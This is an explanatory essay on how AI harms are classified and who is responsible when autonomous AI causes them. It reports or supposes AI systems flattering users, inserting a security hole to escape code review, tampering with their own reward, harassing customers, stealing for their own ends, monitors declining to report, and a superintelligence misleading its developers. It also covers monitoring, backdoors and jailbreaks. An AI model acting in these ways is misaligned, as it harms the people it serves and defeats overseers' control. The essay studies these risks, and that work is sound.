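### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

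Misspecification is hard to classify by intention because a person set the goal but nobody wanted the result. Shah and colleagues put it under misalignment and trace it to specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation.

Flattery is a common example of specification gaming. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it. The model's verdict agreed with the user's opinion 80% of the time. A likely reason is that the people who rated its answers during training gave better ratings to answers they agreed with, which taught the model to agree. If so, the fault was in the developers' instruction, because they rewarded agreement when they wanted sound judgement.

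Shah and colleagues illustrate goal misgeneralisation with a model that learns to get its software changes accepted, whether or not they are good. As the developers come to trust it, they give it more permissions and check its work less. It then submits a change containing a security hole, which later lets it deploy code without review. The fault is mostly in what the system learned, although a fuller set of training examples might have prevented it.

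Even this example may mix the two sources, since Shah and colleagues note that the model may also have earned rewards for accepted changes that had subtle problems, which would be a faulty instruction. One way to separate the sources is to imagine that every reward in training had matched the developers' wishes exactly. Specification gaming would then disappear, but goal misgeneralisation could remain, because correct rewards in familiar situations do not determine what the model will do in new ones.

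The two can also combine. In another experiment, researchers trained models in settings that let them game their reward in small ways, such as by flattery. Some of the models occasionally went further and tampered with their own code to change their reward.

Both faults arise before any user types a word, so in specification gaming the developer, not the user, gives the faulty instruction. In the make-money theft, Brown also made a vague request. Shah and colleagues' definition still places the fault in the system, which seems right for such an ordinary request.

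Sorting harms by intention is less clear when the request is closer to the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that a company tells to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that messages meant to make customers feel guilty work, and it escalates to harassment. The paper classes this as unintentional harm because the company did not seek it, but leaves open whether the company is responsible. If the company read customers' complaints and left the agent running, it would be harder to call the harassment unintended.

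### When misuse means sending out an agent

Ngo argues for dropping the distinction because AI systems are changing from tools into agents. Someone misusing a tool has to keep using it, but an agent only needs to be told what to do, and what follows may look much the same as if it had decided to act by itself. For example, a theft that a person orders and a theft that an agent commits to gain power differ only in how they begin and where the money ends up.

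Ngo also argues that work against one danger is often work against the other:

- A company that monitors what users ask for can use much of the same equipment to monitor what its AI does.
- Someone may plant a backdoor in a model, meaning a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. A model that is only pretending to share its developers' goals may also change its behaviour suddenly. In both cases, researchers have to find the inputs that cause the change.
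- A jailbreak is a message from a person that gets a model to ignore its safety training. A hidden message from another AI could have the same effect.

Shah and colleagues' own plan partly supports him. They test their defences against misuse by having experts act as malicious users, and their defences against misalignment by having experts prompt or retrain the model to try to cause harm. Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability also counts against both risks, since a model that cannot break into a bank cannot do so for a user or on its own initiative.

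Ngo thinks that, for governments, the size of the actor matters more than whether a human or an AI is in charge. People who worry about terrorists making biological weapons may want companies to keep their models closed. But most of the worst biological weapons probably come from states, which will have AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so someone who worries about states might want more open models to help defenders. Similarly, a misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that a major military uses widely.

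Ngo proposes the idea of a *misaligned coalition*, a group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately. It could be a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. Either the humans or the AIs might be in charge, and it's possible that nobody knows which. He thinks the people trying to stop the coalition usually don't need to know.

The best reply to the case against sorting harms by intention is the trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse. A would-be dictator's plan fails if the AI pursues a different goal, so making AIs more obedient protects people from AIs that pursue their own goals but also helps those who would misuse them.

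Ngo's parallels mostly concern detecting and containing dangerous behaviour, where it often doesn't matter who is in charge. It matters much more during training, when the developer decides how closely the model should follow its users. It also matters when breaking up a coalition. If the police arrest Brown, an AI that steals only on his instructions will stop receiving them, but an AI that steals for itself has no reason to stop. Ngo says the distinction is unnecessary most of the time, which allows for these exceptions, but they are large. A government can also use both his scheme and the usual one, by recording an actor's size and who gives the orders.

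### Neither accident nor misuse

Krueger objects to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities, mainly because of how this assigns blame. He expects companies to release AI recklessly, because they gain the benefits while other people bear much of the risk. If a catastrophe follows, calling it an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better. Calling it misuse suggests a villain, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit.

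In the discussion under Krueger's post, several people denied that the word "accident" excuses anyone. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the later Google DeepMind plan, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. He thought Krueger's preferred word, "structural", was more likely to suggest that no particular person or company had done wrong. Byrnes added that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Another commenter suggested "recklessness", but Bensinger answered that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would assume the word didn't apply to them.

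Krueger agreed that Shah had a good point, but he still worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think that developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

Byrnes in turn conceded that "accident" and "misuse" don't divide the risks well. He imagined two countries at war, each with an AI that fights as its generals intended, and everyone dying in the crossfire. He would call this neither an accident nor misuse. He still distinguished between an AI that does what its designers intended and one that does something they never wanted. Krueger doubted even this distinction, because the designers in the war example didn't intend everyone to die. Byrnes regarded such cases as exceptions, while Krueger thought that intentions are generally incomplete.

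Krueger is right that two categories are too few, but he mostly objects to the word "accident". "Misalignment" describes the system, not how careful its developer was. A reckless company and a careful one could build equally misaligned AIs, so anyone assigning blame has to record the developer's conduct separately.

### Harm that people accept without wanting it

Sometimes an outcome serves both the human's goals and the AI's but harms other people. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines Bob, a business owner who will struggle unless he buys an AI that plans business strategy, which would make his business thrive. Bob suspects that if businesses keep buying such systems, the AIs will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as businesses use petrol vehicles despite climate change. Eventually the AIs use all the resources in the universe to keep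 21st-century businesses nominally successful.

Grace argues that this case is both misuse and misalignment. The strange values that prevail are the AIs', but they prevail only because people like Bob knowingly chose the AIs. It may also be an accident by the lawmakers or manufacturers who left the choice to him. She thinks such cases could be a common way for an economy to ruin the future.

Part of the difficulty is that "intend" can mean either wanting a result or knowingly accepting it, as Krueger also pointed out to Bensinger. Bob wants a successful business and foresees the bad future without wanting it. He is misusing the AI if knowingly accepting the harm is enough, but not if misuse requires wanting it. A classification can deal with this by recording what a person wanted separately from what they foresaw.

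That makes Bob easier to describe, but it doesn't help anyone stop him. Checks on customers would not exclude him, because he is an ordinary business owner. The AI does what he bought it for, at least during his lifetime, so he has no reason to complain. If thousands of other owners are making the same choice, his refusal would change nothing, just as one voter changing their mind would not have changed the result of the 11–0 election. Preventing this outcome would probably take a rule that applied to all of them.

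### Causes further back

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that people who think in terms of misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm, which is the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved unexpectedly. Policymakers then try to punish such people or improve such systems, and miss opportunities to act earlier.

Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

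In another example, the technology worked as its builders intended and nobody misused it. According to one disputed view, Europe's railways helped to cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which made it harder to keep a crisis small.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow. They argue that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. For example, a rival might have released an equally dangerous AI the next week.

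They offer this *structural perspective* to add to the ideas of misuse and accident, not replace them, and the Uber crash shows why both are useful. The crash would not have happened if the engineers had left the brake on, so it was not a structural harm by the Google DeepMind definition, which excludes harms that a change in a few people's behaviour would have prevented. But the pressures on the engineers explain why they made a dangerous choice, and why others in their position might do the same.

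Dafoe later co-wrote the Google DeepMind plan with Shah and others. It lists structural risks as its fourth area but offers no programme for reducing them. A company could carry out every safeguard in the plan without reducing the competitive pressure on its own engineers. Shah and colleagues accept that technical measures are only half of what is needed and that governance matters at least as much.

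### Sorting by accountability

Critch and Russell tried to build these causes into the classification itself. In *TASRA* they sort risks to whole societies by whose actions led to the risk, whether those people acted together and whether they acted deliberately. The result is six types, which Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists in a survey of such schemes:

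1. **Diffusion of responsibility.** Nobody in particular is mainly responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes.
2. **Bigger than expected.** A company creates artificial hate speech to test its filters, and the collection leaks onto the internet.
3. **Worse than expected.** An email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous. Over several years it makes a large part of the population anxious and distrustful.
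4. **Wilful indifference.** A company's automated system harms its users, and managers ignore employees' warnings because the system is profitable.
5. **Criminal weaponisation.** Criminals turn an AI to harmful purposes, such as by making a delivery drone carry explosives.
6. **State weaponisation.** A state uses AI as a weapon.

This scheme answers Krueger's complaint better than the others because it separates developers who made an honest error from developers who knew and did not care. It still relies on intention, but Critch and Russell ask about the intentions of the AI's creators rather than those of the user or the AI. Types 2 to 6 all depend on what the creators intended and whether the technology served those intentions. Type 1 covers cases in which no single institution created the problem.

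They also warn that a classification can cover every case without being useful, such as one that sorts risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They suggest judging a scheme by whether it reveals new risks or points to ways of reducing them.

The three Zonda thefts are much smaller than the harms Critch and Russell have in mind, but they show what each scheme identifies.

| | Google DeepMind's areas | MIT's entity and intention | Accountability types |
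|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered theft | Misuse | Human, intentional | Criminal weaponisation |
| Make-money theft | Misalignment | AI, intentional | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference |
| Power-seeking theft | Misalignment | AI, intentional | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference |

All three schemes separate the ordered theft from the others, but none separates the make-money theft from the power-seeking theft. In both, the AI expected its actions to lead to the theft, and the developer did not want it. The difference still matters to a user, because adding the word "legally" might have prevented the make-money theft, but no wording would have prevented the power-seeking theft, since Brown had not asked for anything.

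Some recent work classifies harms along more than one dimension. Chin uses seven, including intention, whether the model succeeded at something harmful or failed at something useful, and whether one system or several caused the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has one variable for how far a system departs from its intended goals and another for how harmful its users' purposes are, and both can be high in the same case. This fits Grace's business owner, or a criminal whose AI has plans of its own, better than a choice between misuse and misalignment.

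### What the choice changes in practice

The classification matters in practice because how well the main safeguards work against the three thefts depends on who intended the harm.

| Safeguard | Ordered theft | Make-money theft | Power-seeking theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | Could help | No help | No help |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Helps | No harmful request to refuse | No request to refuse |
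| Training the model to do what its user means | May increase the risk | Helps | Helps |
| Monitoring what the AI does | Helps | Helps | Helps if the AI cannot evade it |
| Limiting what the AI can reach | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Ngo argues that monitoring is useful in every case, because a sudden attempt to enter hundreds of bank accounts is suspicious whoever wanted it. But if the AI may have aims of its own, a developer has to set up monitoring differently to avoid two problems that don't arise when the only adversary is a human customer. Companies increasingly use AI to watch other AI, and Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned monitor might choose not to report what it sees. They also warn against using a monitor's alarms to train the model, since the model may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

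Tracing an agent to its owner is also useful in every case, but the details of the method depend on the owner's intention. Chocron and colleagues propose placing distinctive content where a harmful agent will read it, then asking the company that hosts the model to search its records for that content. If the owner means no harm, an unusual reference code is enough. A malicious owner might filter out or reword such codes, so investigators instead use details that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject and page layout. The search would lead to Brown's account after any of the three thefts, including the power-seeking theft, in which he gave no order.

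Vetting users is the safeguard that depends most on who intended the harm. Chin lists customer checks only under intentional harm, and Shah and colleagues propose vetting users only as a defence against misuse. Their plan for misalignment includes "access control", which there means restricting what the model can reach, not who may use it.

A background check on Brown might have prevented the ordered theft if he had a criminal record or gave a false name. In the make-money theft, he would pass the check because he is an honest customer who worded his request badly. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate computers, focuses on cybersecurity risks of this kind, which arise without any malicious instruction. In the power-seeking theft, the danger would be the same even if the only user were the bank's head of security.

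A developer that prepared only for misuse might check its customers thoroughly and then give the approved ones an AI with unrestricted internet access. That could be a reasonable policy against criminals, but it would leave an AI with its own aims free to reach the bank.

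## The view that people stay responsible however autonomous the system is

People who think that humans stay responsible for whatever an AI does, however autonomous it is, argue that humans choose what to train the system for, what to give it access to and when to release it. An AI has unrestricted internet access, for example, only because somebody gave it that access. If the developer told Zonda National Bank that "the system decided" to rob it, the bank could ask who had let the system decide, and the answer would be a person or a group of people.

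Someone who holds this view can still accept that the AI caused the theft, or even that it had its own aim. They deny only that either fact excuses the people behind it.

### AI as a tool

The simplest version of the view treats AI as a tool. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Bryson (2010) uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own, and says that a robot can be a servant without being a person. People determine a robot's goals directly, or indirectly by specifying its intelligence or how it acquires that intelligence. In every case, the robot exists because people deliberately decided to build it. When a tool does damage, we normally blame the operator, or the manufacturer if the tool was badly made, and Bryson would treat AI the same way. She sees no technological reason to expect moral judgement from an autonomous gun, just as nobody expects it from a dishwasher.

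She also worries about who benefits when people blame machines. She compares this to blaming the abuses at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, on a few "bad apples" among the privates, when ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command that created their environment. In Princeton CITP's *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, she adds that talk of "killer robots" protects the people and organisations that are the real moral actors.

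The philosopher Deborah Johnson reached a similar conclusion from the traditional conditions for moral agency. According to *Computer systems* (2006), computers meet four of the five conditions but cannot meet the last, an intention to act that comes from the agent's own freedom. Johnson still considered computers morally relevant because they have a kind of directedness that natural objects lack. She later co-wrote *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, which argues against the idea that complex technology will inevitably leave nobody responsible.

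The tool view is weakest in its claim that humans have what Bryson calls "full authorship" of a robot's goals. Nobody programmed the Zonda AI to be willing to rob banks. Its developers did specify how it would learn, which Bryson counts as the most indirect form of authorship, but that shows only that they were among the causes of the theft, not that they were to blame. In *Servers and Waiters*, Cofone (2018) argues that AI agents lie on a continuum between tools and people, and that laws which force them into either category assign responsibility badly. If he is right, defenders of human responsibility need a reason that still holds when the AI is not much like a tool.

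### The delegation argument

One such reason is that a person who hands over a task answers for how it is done. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, develops this idea to deal with harms that nobody foresaw. (She later led the work on *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*.) She borrows an example from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci: cooking with an oven is different from having someone cook for you. An autonomous system is more like the cook, because its function is to take over decisions that a person would otherwise make. Her argument then has four steps:

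1. Anyone who puts an autonomous system to work delegates decisions to it.
2. Delegating means starting the task, letting the system take a person's place in it, and authorising the system to act in one's name.
3. Someone who does all this has to answer for the results as if they had acted personally.
4. Losing control afterwards is no excuse, because they chose to give it up. A drunk driver may barely know what is happening when the car hits a child, but still chose to drink and then to drive.

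Starting something doesn't by itself make a person responsible for the harm that follows. If I organise a cricket match and a batsman hits a ball that knocks a fielder unconscious, I am not responsible, because the batsman wasn't acting on my behalf.

Porter applies the argument to users, to the regulators who approve a system and to the developers who set its limits and judge it ready. All of them must be prepared to justify their decisions. By her strict standard, they are also to blame if they were negligent, if they ignored matters such as whether the people at risk would get any of the benefit, or if their purpose did not justify the risk. In her example, a self-driving car injures a child while taking a woman called Jacinta to the supermarket. Jacinta is partly to blame if she only wanted to enjoy a new toy, even if she was not careless, but she may not be if she chose the car because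 it was safer or polluted less.

The ordered theft is an easy case, because Brown authorised exactly what the AI did. In the make-money theft, he authorised the AI to choose how to make money, so under Porter's argument he must answer for its choice. He may also be blameworthy under that argument, unless his campaign was important enough to justify the risk. This seems too harsh, because most people who ask an AI for help with money have no especially noble purpose and don't know they are putting a bank in danger. Porter replies that people with a smaller part in the decision bear less of the blame, and that users can partly rely on the assurances of developers and regulators. Most of the blame would then fall on the developer, which knew far more than Brown about what the AI might do.

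Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, put more of the burden on the user. They argue that people are entitled to act freely in society only if they can respect other people's freedom and take the blame for violating it. A machine cannot do this, so it has no right to act on its own and needs the user to lend it that right. They expect putting the burden on users to encourage careful use and indirectly push companies to make safer machines. But it would make Brown the main person to blame for the make-money theft, although he could not have inspected or retrained the model.

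Delegation does least to explain who is responsible for the power-seeking theft. Brown gave the AI no task, and it was not acting in his place or anyone else's when it sent the money to its own accounts. Porter thinks a human delegate who deliberately goes beyond their instructions shares responsibility with the person who appointed them. She thinks an AI that could act deliberately would also share responsibility with the people who delegated to it, though she did not believe the systems of 2021 could. But delegation seems a weak reason to hold the developer responsible for this theft, because the developer authorised the AI to help its users, not to enrich itself. A better complaint is that the developer released a system that might do such a thing.

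### The risk-taking argument

The complaint against the developer does not depend on whether the AI was acting for anyone. The developer knows that it cannot predict everything a trained model will do, and that other people will suffer if the model does something terrible. If it releases the model anyway, it cannot excuse itself by saying the harm came as a surprise, because it knew surprises were likely.

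Taddeo and Blanchard call their version of this argument a "moral gambit". Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that it would also hold people responsible for harms that are not their responsibility. A person who goes on holiday knows that criminals might mug them or that the plane might crash, but is not responsible if either happens.

The comparison is not very close, since a traveller mostly risks their own safety. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Porter quotes, points out that it makes a moral difference whether I risk my own life or somebody else's to earn a fortune. Still, a better example would support the objection. Every driver knows that a child could run into the road, but we don't blame careful drivers when it happens. Knowing that harm is possible is not enough for blame, which also depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, what the risk is for, and whether there was a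 safer way to get the same benefit.

Porter's distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain why releasing an AI may be worse than driving. She defines risk as a situation in which people can put a fairly exact probability on each outcome, and uncertainty as one in which they cannot list all the outcomes in advance. Driving mostly involves risk, since insurers have records of millions of accidents. A developer with a new kind of model faces much more uncertainty, and its estimate of the danger may be badly wrong.

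The argument adds little to the case against Brown in the ordered theft, since he wanted the money stolen, but it strengthens the case against a developer that knew criminals would try to use its model. In the make-money theft, it also applies mainly to the developer. Anyone who had read about Claude Opus 5's invented supplier bids could expect that a model might cheat when asked to make money, but an ordinary user might never have heard of them.

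It applies best to the power-seeking theft, the case that delegation handles worst. Shah and colleagues had already warned of power-seeking, so a developer could not claim that nobody had foreseen it. The warning was uncertain, but a developer that releases a model before anyone knows whether the warning is right is risking other people's money. Brown did not knowingly take such a risk.

Suppose the developer had taken every known precaution. If the precautions made a theft very unlikely, the developer would resemble the careful driver. But if it knew that a serious danger remained, the precautions would not be much of a defence, because it could have waited. Porter's standard is stricter in one respect, since she holds that a careful developer is still to blame if it took the risk only to sell more units. She also holds that some risks are too severe to take even for a good purpose.

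Luck is a problem for the argument. Two developers might release equally dangerous models for the same reasons, and only one of the models might rob a bank. People would almost certainly be angrier with that model's developer, even though both developers took the same risk. Porter follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in saying that the unlucky developer is to blame for more things but is no more blameworthy.

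### The abundance argument

The first two arguments are replies to the worry that autonomous AI will leave a "responsibility gap", with nobody responsible for what it does. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks instead that many people will be responsible at once, and that the difficulty will be deciding what to do about it.

Kiener uses "responsible" in a weaker sense than "to blame". In his sense, people are responsible, or *answerable*, if others can reasonably ask them to explain and justify what they did. His main example is Bernard Williams's story of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he took care and could not have stopped in time.

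Kiener concludes that a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. In an accident with a self-driving car, the people answerable could include the software engineers, the testers, the designers of the warning signals, the safety consultants and the owner. Having made only a small contribution may make a person's duty to explain less pressing, but it doesn't remove that duty.

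On this view, a person's responsibility also does not shrink because others share it. Kiener borrows Zimmerman's point that responsibility is not divided up like a pie. Chockler and Halpern's score for Brown falls if the AI already had its own reason to rob the bank, but Kiener holds that a second cause does not excuse the first, so Brown would be just as answerable as before.

He does excuse people whose actions were only a backup, so if Brown's order arrived after the AI had emptied the accounts, Brown would not be responsible for the theft, though he would still be responsible for trying to order one.

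Who is answerable for the three thefts depends mostly on what each person was obliged to guard against. The developer is answerable for all three. In the ordered theft, the deployer and Brown are answerable too, and Brown is plainly to blame. In the make-money theft, Brown is answerable only if robbery is a risk that an ordinary user should guard against when asking an AI to make money. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI has a general obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with that activity. This is plausible for the owner of a self-driving car, because everyone knows that cars can hit people. It is less plausible for Brown in the make-money theft, and even less plausible in the power-seeking theft, where he only talked.

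With so many people answerable, the bank faces a dilemma. It cannot practically demand an explanation from hundreds of engineers, testers and managers, but picking out two or three of them would be arbitrary and unjust. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke similarly worry that if everyone in a group is responsible, nobody may be held to account. Kiener suggests that someone can volunteer to be answerable. If the developer declares in advance that it will answer for whatever its model does, the bank can fairly demand an explanation from the developer.

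This is a sensible arrangement if the developer keeps its word. But Kiener also suggests that, once people reliably answer for harm, there may be no need to blame anyone unless the answers reveal some fault. That fits the lorry driver, who was unlucky, better than it fits a company that knowingly took a large risk for profit and whose employees all did their jobs carefully. The employees' explanations might be honest, and the bank's clients could still reasonably complain about the decision to release the model at all. Porter would call that decision blameworthy, so her stricter standard usefully adds to Kiener's.

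### Altered models and superintelligence

All three arguments rely on somebody making an informed choice while they still have some control. That person is harder to find when a model is *open-weight*, meaning its developer publishes the weights, because anyone can download and retrain it. Suppose a stranger undoes the model's training against helping with crimes and posts the new version online, and Brown uses it to rob the bank.

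The stranger has taken over the developer's role in Porter's argument by setting the final limits on the system and judging it ready to use. Porter excludes a researcher whose discovery ends up in somebody else's product, and the original developer might claim a similar position. That claim would be fairly strong if the stranger had rebuilt most of the model, but weak if removing the safeguards took an afternoon. The developer would find the risk-taking argument harder to escape, because it knew that strangers would alter the model and that it could not recall the weights. Kiener would probably count both the developer and the stranger as answerable. In practice the stranger may be anonymous, and then an abundance of responsible people does little to help the bank.

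A system more capable than its makers weakens the arguments in a different way. Porter assumes that everyone who delegates does so voluntarily, but admits that people may one day be unable to opt out of using autonomous systems. A superintelligence could also influence the choice to delegate. Technology already influences choices in small ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of search engines, which affect what people see by how they order results. A superintelligence might persuade its developers that it was safe, or mislead them about what they were approving. Their final decision to release it would then reveal little about them.

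We blame a drunk driver for choices made while sober, and we could similarly blame developers for choices they made before the system was able to manipulate them, such as continuing to train it without a reliable way to check its aims. People would then stay responsible for a superintelligence, but for a decision that may have been made years before the harm. Kiener's kind of responsibility is also less useful for a superintelligence, because answering for a harm requires somebody to answer to, and there might be no one left after a large enough catastrophe.

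Some arguments for excusing the AI are also weaker in the power-seeking theft. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) accepts that machines may choose their actions, but excuses them because their designers determined in advance the beliefs and desires behind those choices. That is roughly true of the AI in the ordered theft, if its developers trained it to obey. In the power-seeking theft, the designers created the conditions for the AI's desire for influence, but they didn't choose that desire or know about it.

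### Dogs, employees and children

Defenders of human responsibility often point out that we already hold people responsible for things that act on their own. If a horse breaks loose and wrecks a farmers' market, the owner is usually liable, either automatically or for failing to take enough care. Schaerer and colleagues have proposed treating the owner of a semi-autonomous machine the same way.

Johnson and Mario Verdicchio accept that manufacturers and owners should not escape liability, but they think the comparison with animals is misleading. They argue that owners only train their animals, whereas people create every part of a robot and fully understand its circuits. In *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), John Danaher doubts that anyone fully understands a robot built by large teams from existing parts. He adds that understanding is not enough for responsibility,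 since scientists have mapped the nerve cells of a species of tiny worm and nobody thinks this makes them responsible for what the worms do. He also describes how the neuroscientist José Delgado stopped a charging bull by sending radio signals to electrodes in its brain. We could demand similar controls on pets but don't, probably because it would be cruel. If so, how much control we expect owners to have depends partly on the moral status of what they own.

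Danaher is right that the comparison is useful against someone who thinks that autonomy alone excuses the owner. But it would be a poor guide to superintelligence, because dog owners are much cleverer than their dogs and know roughly what harm a dog can do. A muzzle works because the dog cannot persuade anyone to remove it. The comparison also directs attention to the owner, who in Brown's case is the person least able to change how the AI behaves.

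Employees are a closer match, since they can plan and have aims of their own. We would blame a shopkeeper who ordered an assistant to rob a bank. We might partly blame a shopkeeper who demanded a large sum from the assistant by Friday without asking where it would come from. We would not normally blame a shopkeeper whose assistant secretly robbed a bank to enrich himself. These verdicts seem right for Brown in the three thefts, but the last would excuse the developer too easily. A shopkeeper hires an adult whose character other people formed, whereas the developer's training produced whatever character the AI has.

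An employee can share the blame. Porter argues that a lawyer who evicts a poor tenant on a landlord's instructions is partly responsible, because she could have refused or resigned. If an AI is not a fitting target of blame, people have to take all of it. Employers also keep control partly because employees need their wages and fear prison, whereas a superintelligence might need nothing that its developer could withhold.

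The comparison with parents allows for a being that starts out dependent and becomes more capable. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke note that we don't give small children full freedom to act, because they cannot yet recognise other people's rights or take responsibility for violating them. Parents supervise them in the meantime. As children grow up, their abilities and accountability increase more or less together, and by the time they are strong enough to do serious damage, most understand why they shouldn't.

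An AI might not develop in that order. It could become better than its makers at breaking into banks long before anyone had reason to trust its values, and its training could take months instead of eighteen years. Parents can also eventually stop answering for their children because the grown children become responsible for themselves. A superintelligence might outgrow its makers' supervision without ever becoming something that can fairly be blamed, and its makers would then have no one to pass the responsibility to.

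## The view that autonomy leaves a gap in responsibility or makes the machine responsible

A harm leaves a *responsibility gap* when blame seems appropriate but nobody is a fitting target for it. Some philosophers think machines that learn already cause such harms. Others think a sufficiently autonomous machine would fill the gap, because the machine itself would be to blame.

### The argument for a gap

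Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term for machines that learn. With one premise about the machine itself, which later writers supplied, the argument goes like this:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew enough about what it might do.
2. When a machine learns, its makers and users lose some of that control and knowledge.
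3. For some harms, therefore, no maker or user had enough of either.
4. The machine is not a fitting target of blame.
5. For some harms, therefore, nobody is to blame.

Matthias explains the role of control using the example of an operating manual. In the manual, the manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, which lets the owner predict the results and so take over responsibility for them. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If you burn your house down while using a candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that.

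No one can write a complete manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to how people use it. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait. The wait is also not a fault in the usual sense, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Similarly, the developer of the Zonda AI might know that it rarely commits crimes but be unable to predict that a chat about politics would lead to one.

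The lift example favours Matthias's argument because the lift keeps changing. If a model's weights stay fixed after training, the developer can at least test the same model that customers will use, though the tests may miss rare behaviour.

Matthias also admits in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without warning people of the dangers. He calls this a different point, but the risk-taking argument depends on it. His main answer is that society has no real alternative, because simple, checkable programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control or planetary exploration. That is a reasonable defence of another of his examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist, but a poor defence of giving a general-purpose AI unrestricted access to the internet.

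### Programmer, commander and machine

Matthias concentrates on the people, but Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, also asks whether the machine could be to blame. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately, not by mistake, bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that killing them would frighten others. The same act by a human pilot would be a war crime.

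Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, killing people without anyone answering for the decision treats them like vermin. He then looks for someone to hold responsible.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, an autonomous machine can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

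The commanding officer seems a better candidate, though Sparrow thinks that at some level of autonomy it becomes unfair to blame the officer for what the aircraft chooses to do. We hold officers responsible when artillery shells land in the wrong place, but a shell doesn't make choices, and the officer's orders only influence the aircraft's choices without determining them.

The last candidate is the aircraft itself, which Sparrow argues could be responsible only if people could punish it. They could dock any wages it earned, lock it up, damage it or destroy it, but he counts these as punishment only if the machine suffers in a way that would make us feel we owed it something if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a person in the moral sense, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives.

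Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier. A child is autonomous enough that the officer doesn't fully control what happens, but not mature enough to take the blame. He expects military machines to stay in this middle position for the foreseeable future, and concludes that using them is wrong. An army could declare the officer responsible, but it might then punish officers for things they could not control.

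Much of this depends on Sparrow's claim that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. We don't usually apply that rule to people. If a commander gives a rifle to an adult soldier with a history of attacking prisoners, and the soldier shoots some prisoners, we blame both of them, even though the soldier chose freely. The commander isn't to blame in the same way as the soldier, but Sparrow needs to show that the commander isn't to blame at all.

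The child soldier example also seems to count against his view. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, uses it to argue that the officer who armed the child is responsible for the deaths. Most people would probably find that more natural than saying nobody is.

### Other kinds of gap

Even if someone is always to blame, other kinds of responsibility may be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps:

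- **Culpability.** Nobody is to blame for a harm. This is the gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe.
- **Moral accountability.** People cannot explain their own actions to each other. For example, a doctor who relies on an AI may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
- **Public accountability.** Officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens, perhaps because the decisions rely on a private company's system.
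- **Active responsibility.** The people who build or use AI don't realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or they lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

Brown is guilty of the theft he ordered, so there is no gap in culpability. But the developer's engineers may still be unable to explain why the model helped him, and they may never have thought that stopping him was their job.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that gaps in culpability existed before AI. Large companies and bureaucracies can do harm that no individual employee could have predicted or prevented. AI makes such gaps more common because it involves more people and because the AI system itself is hard to understand.

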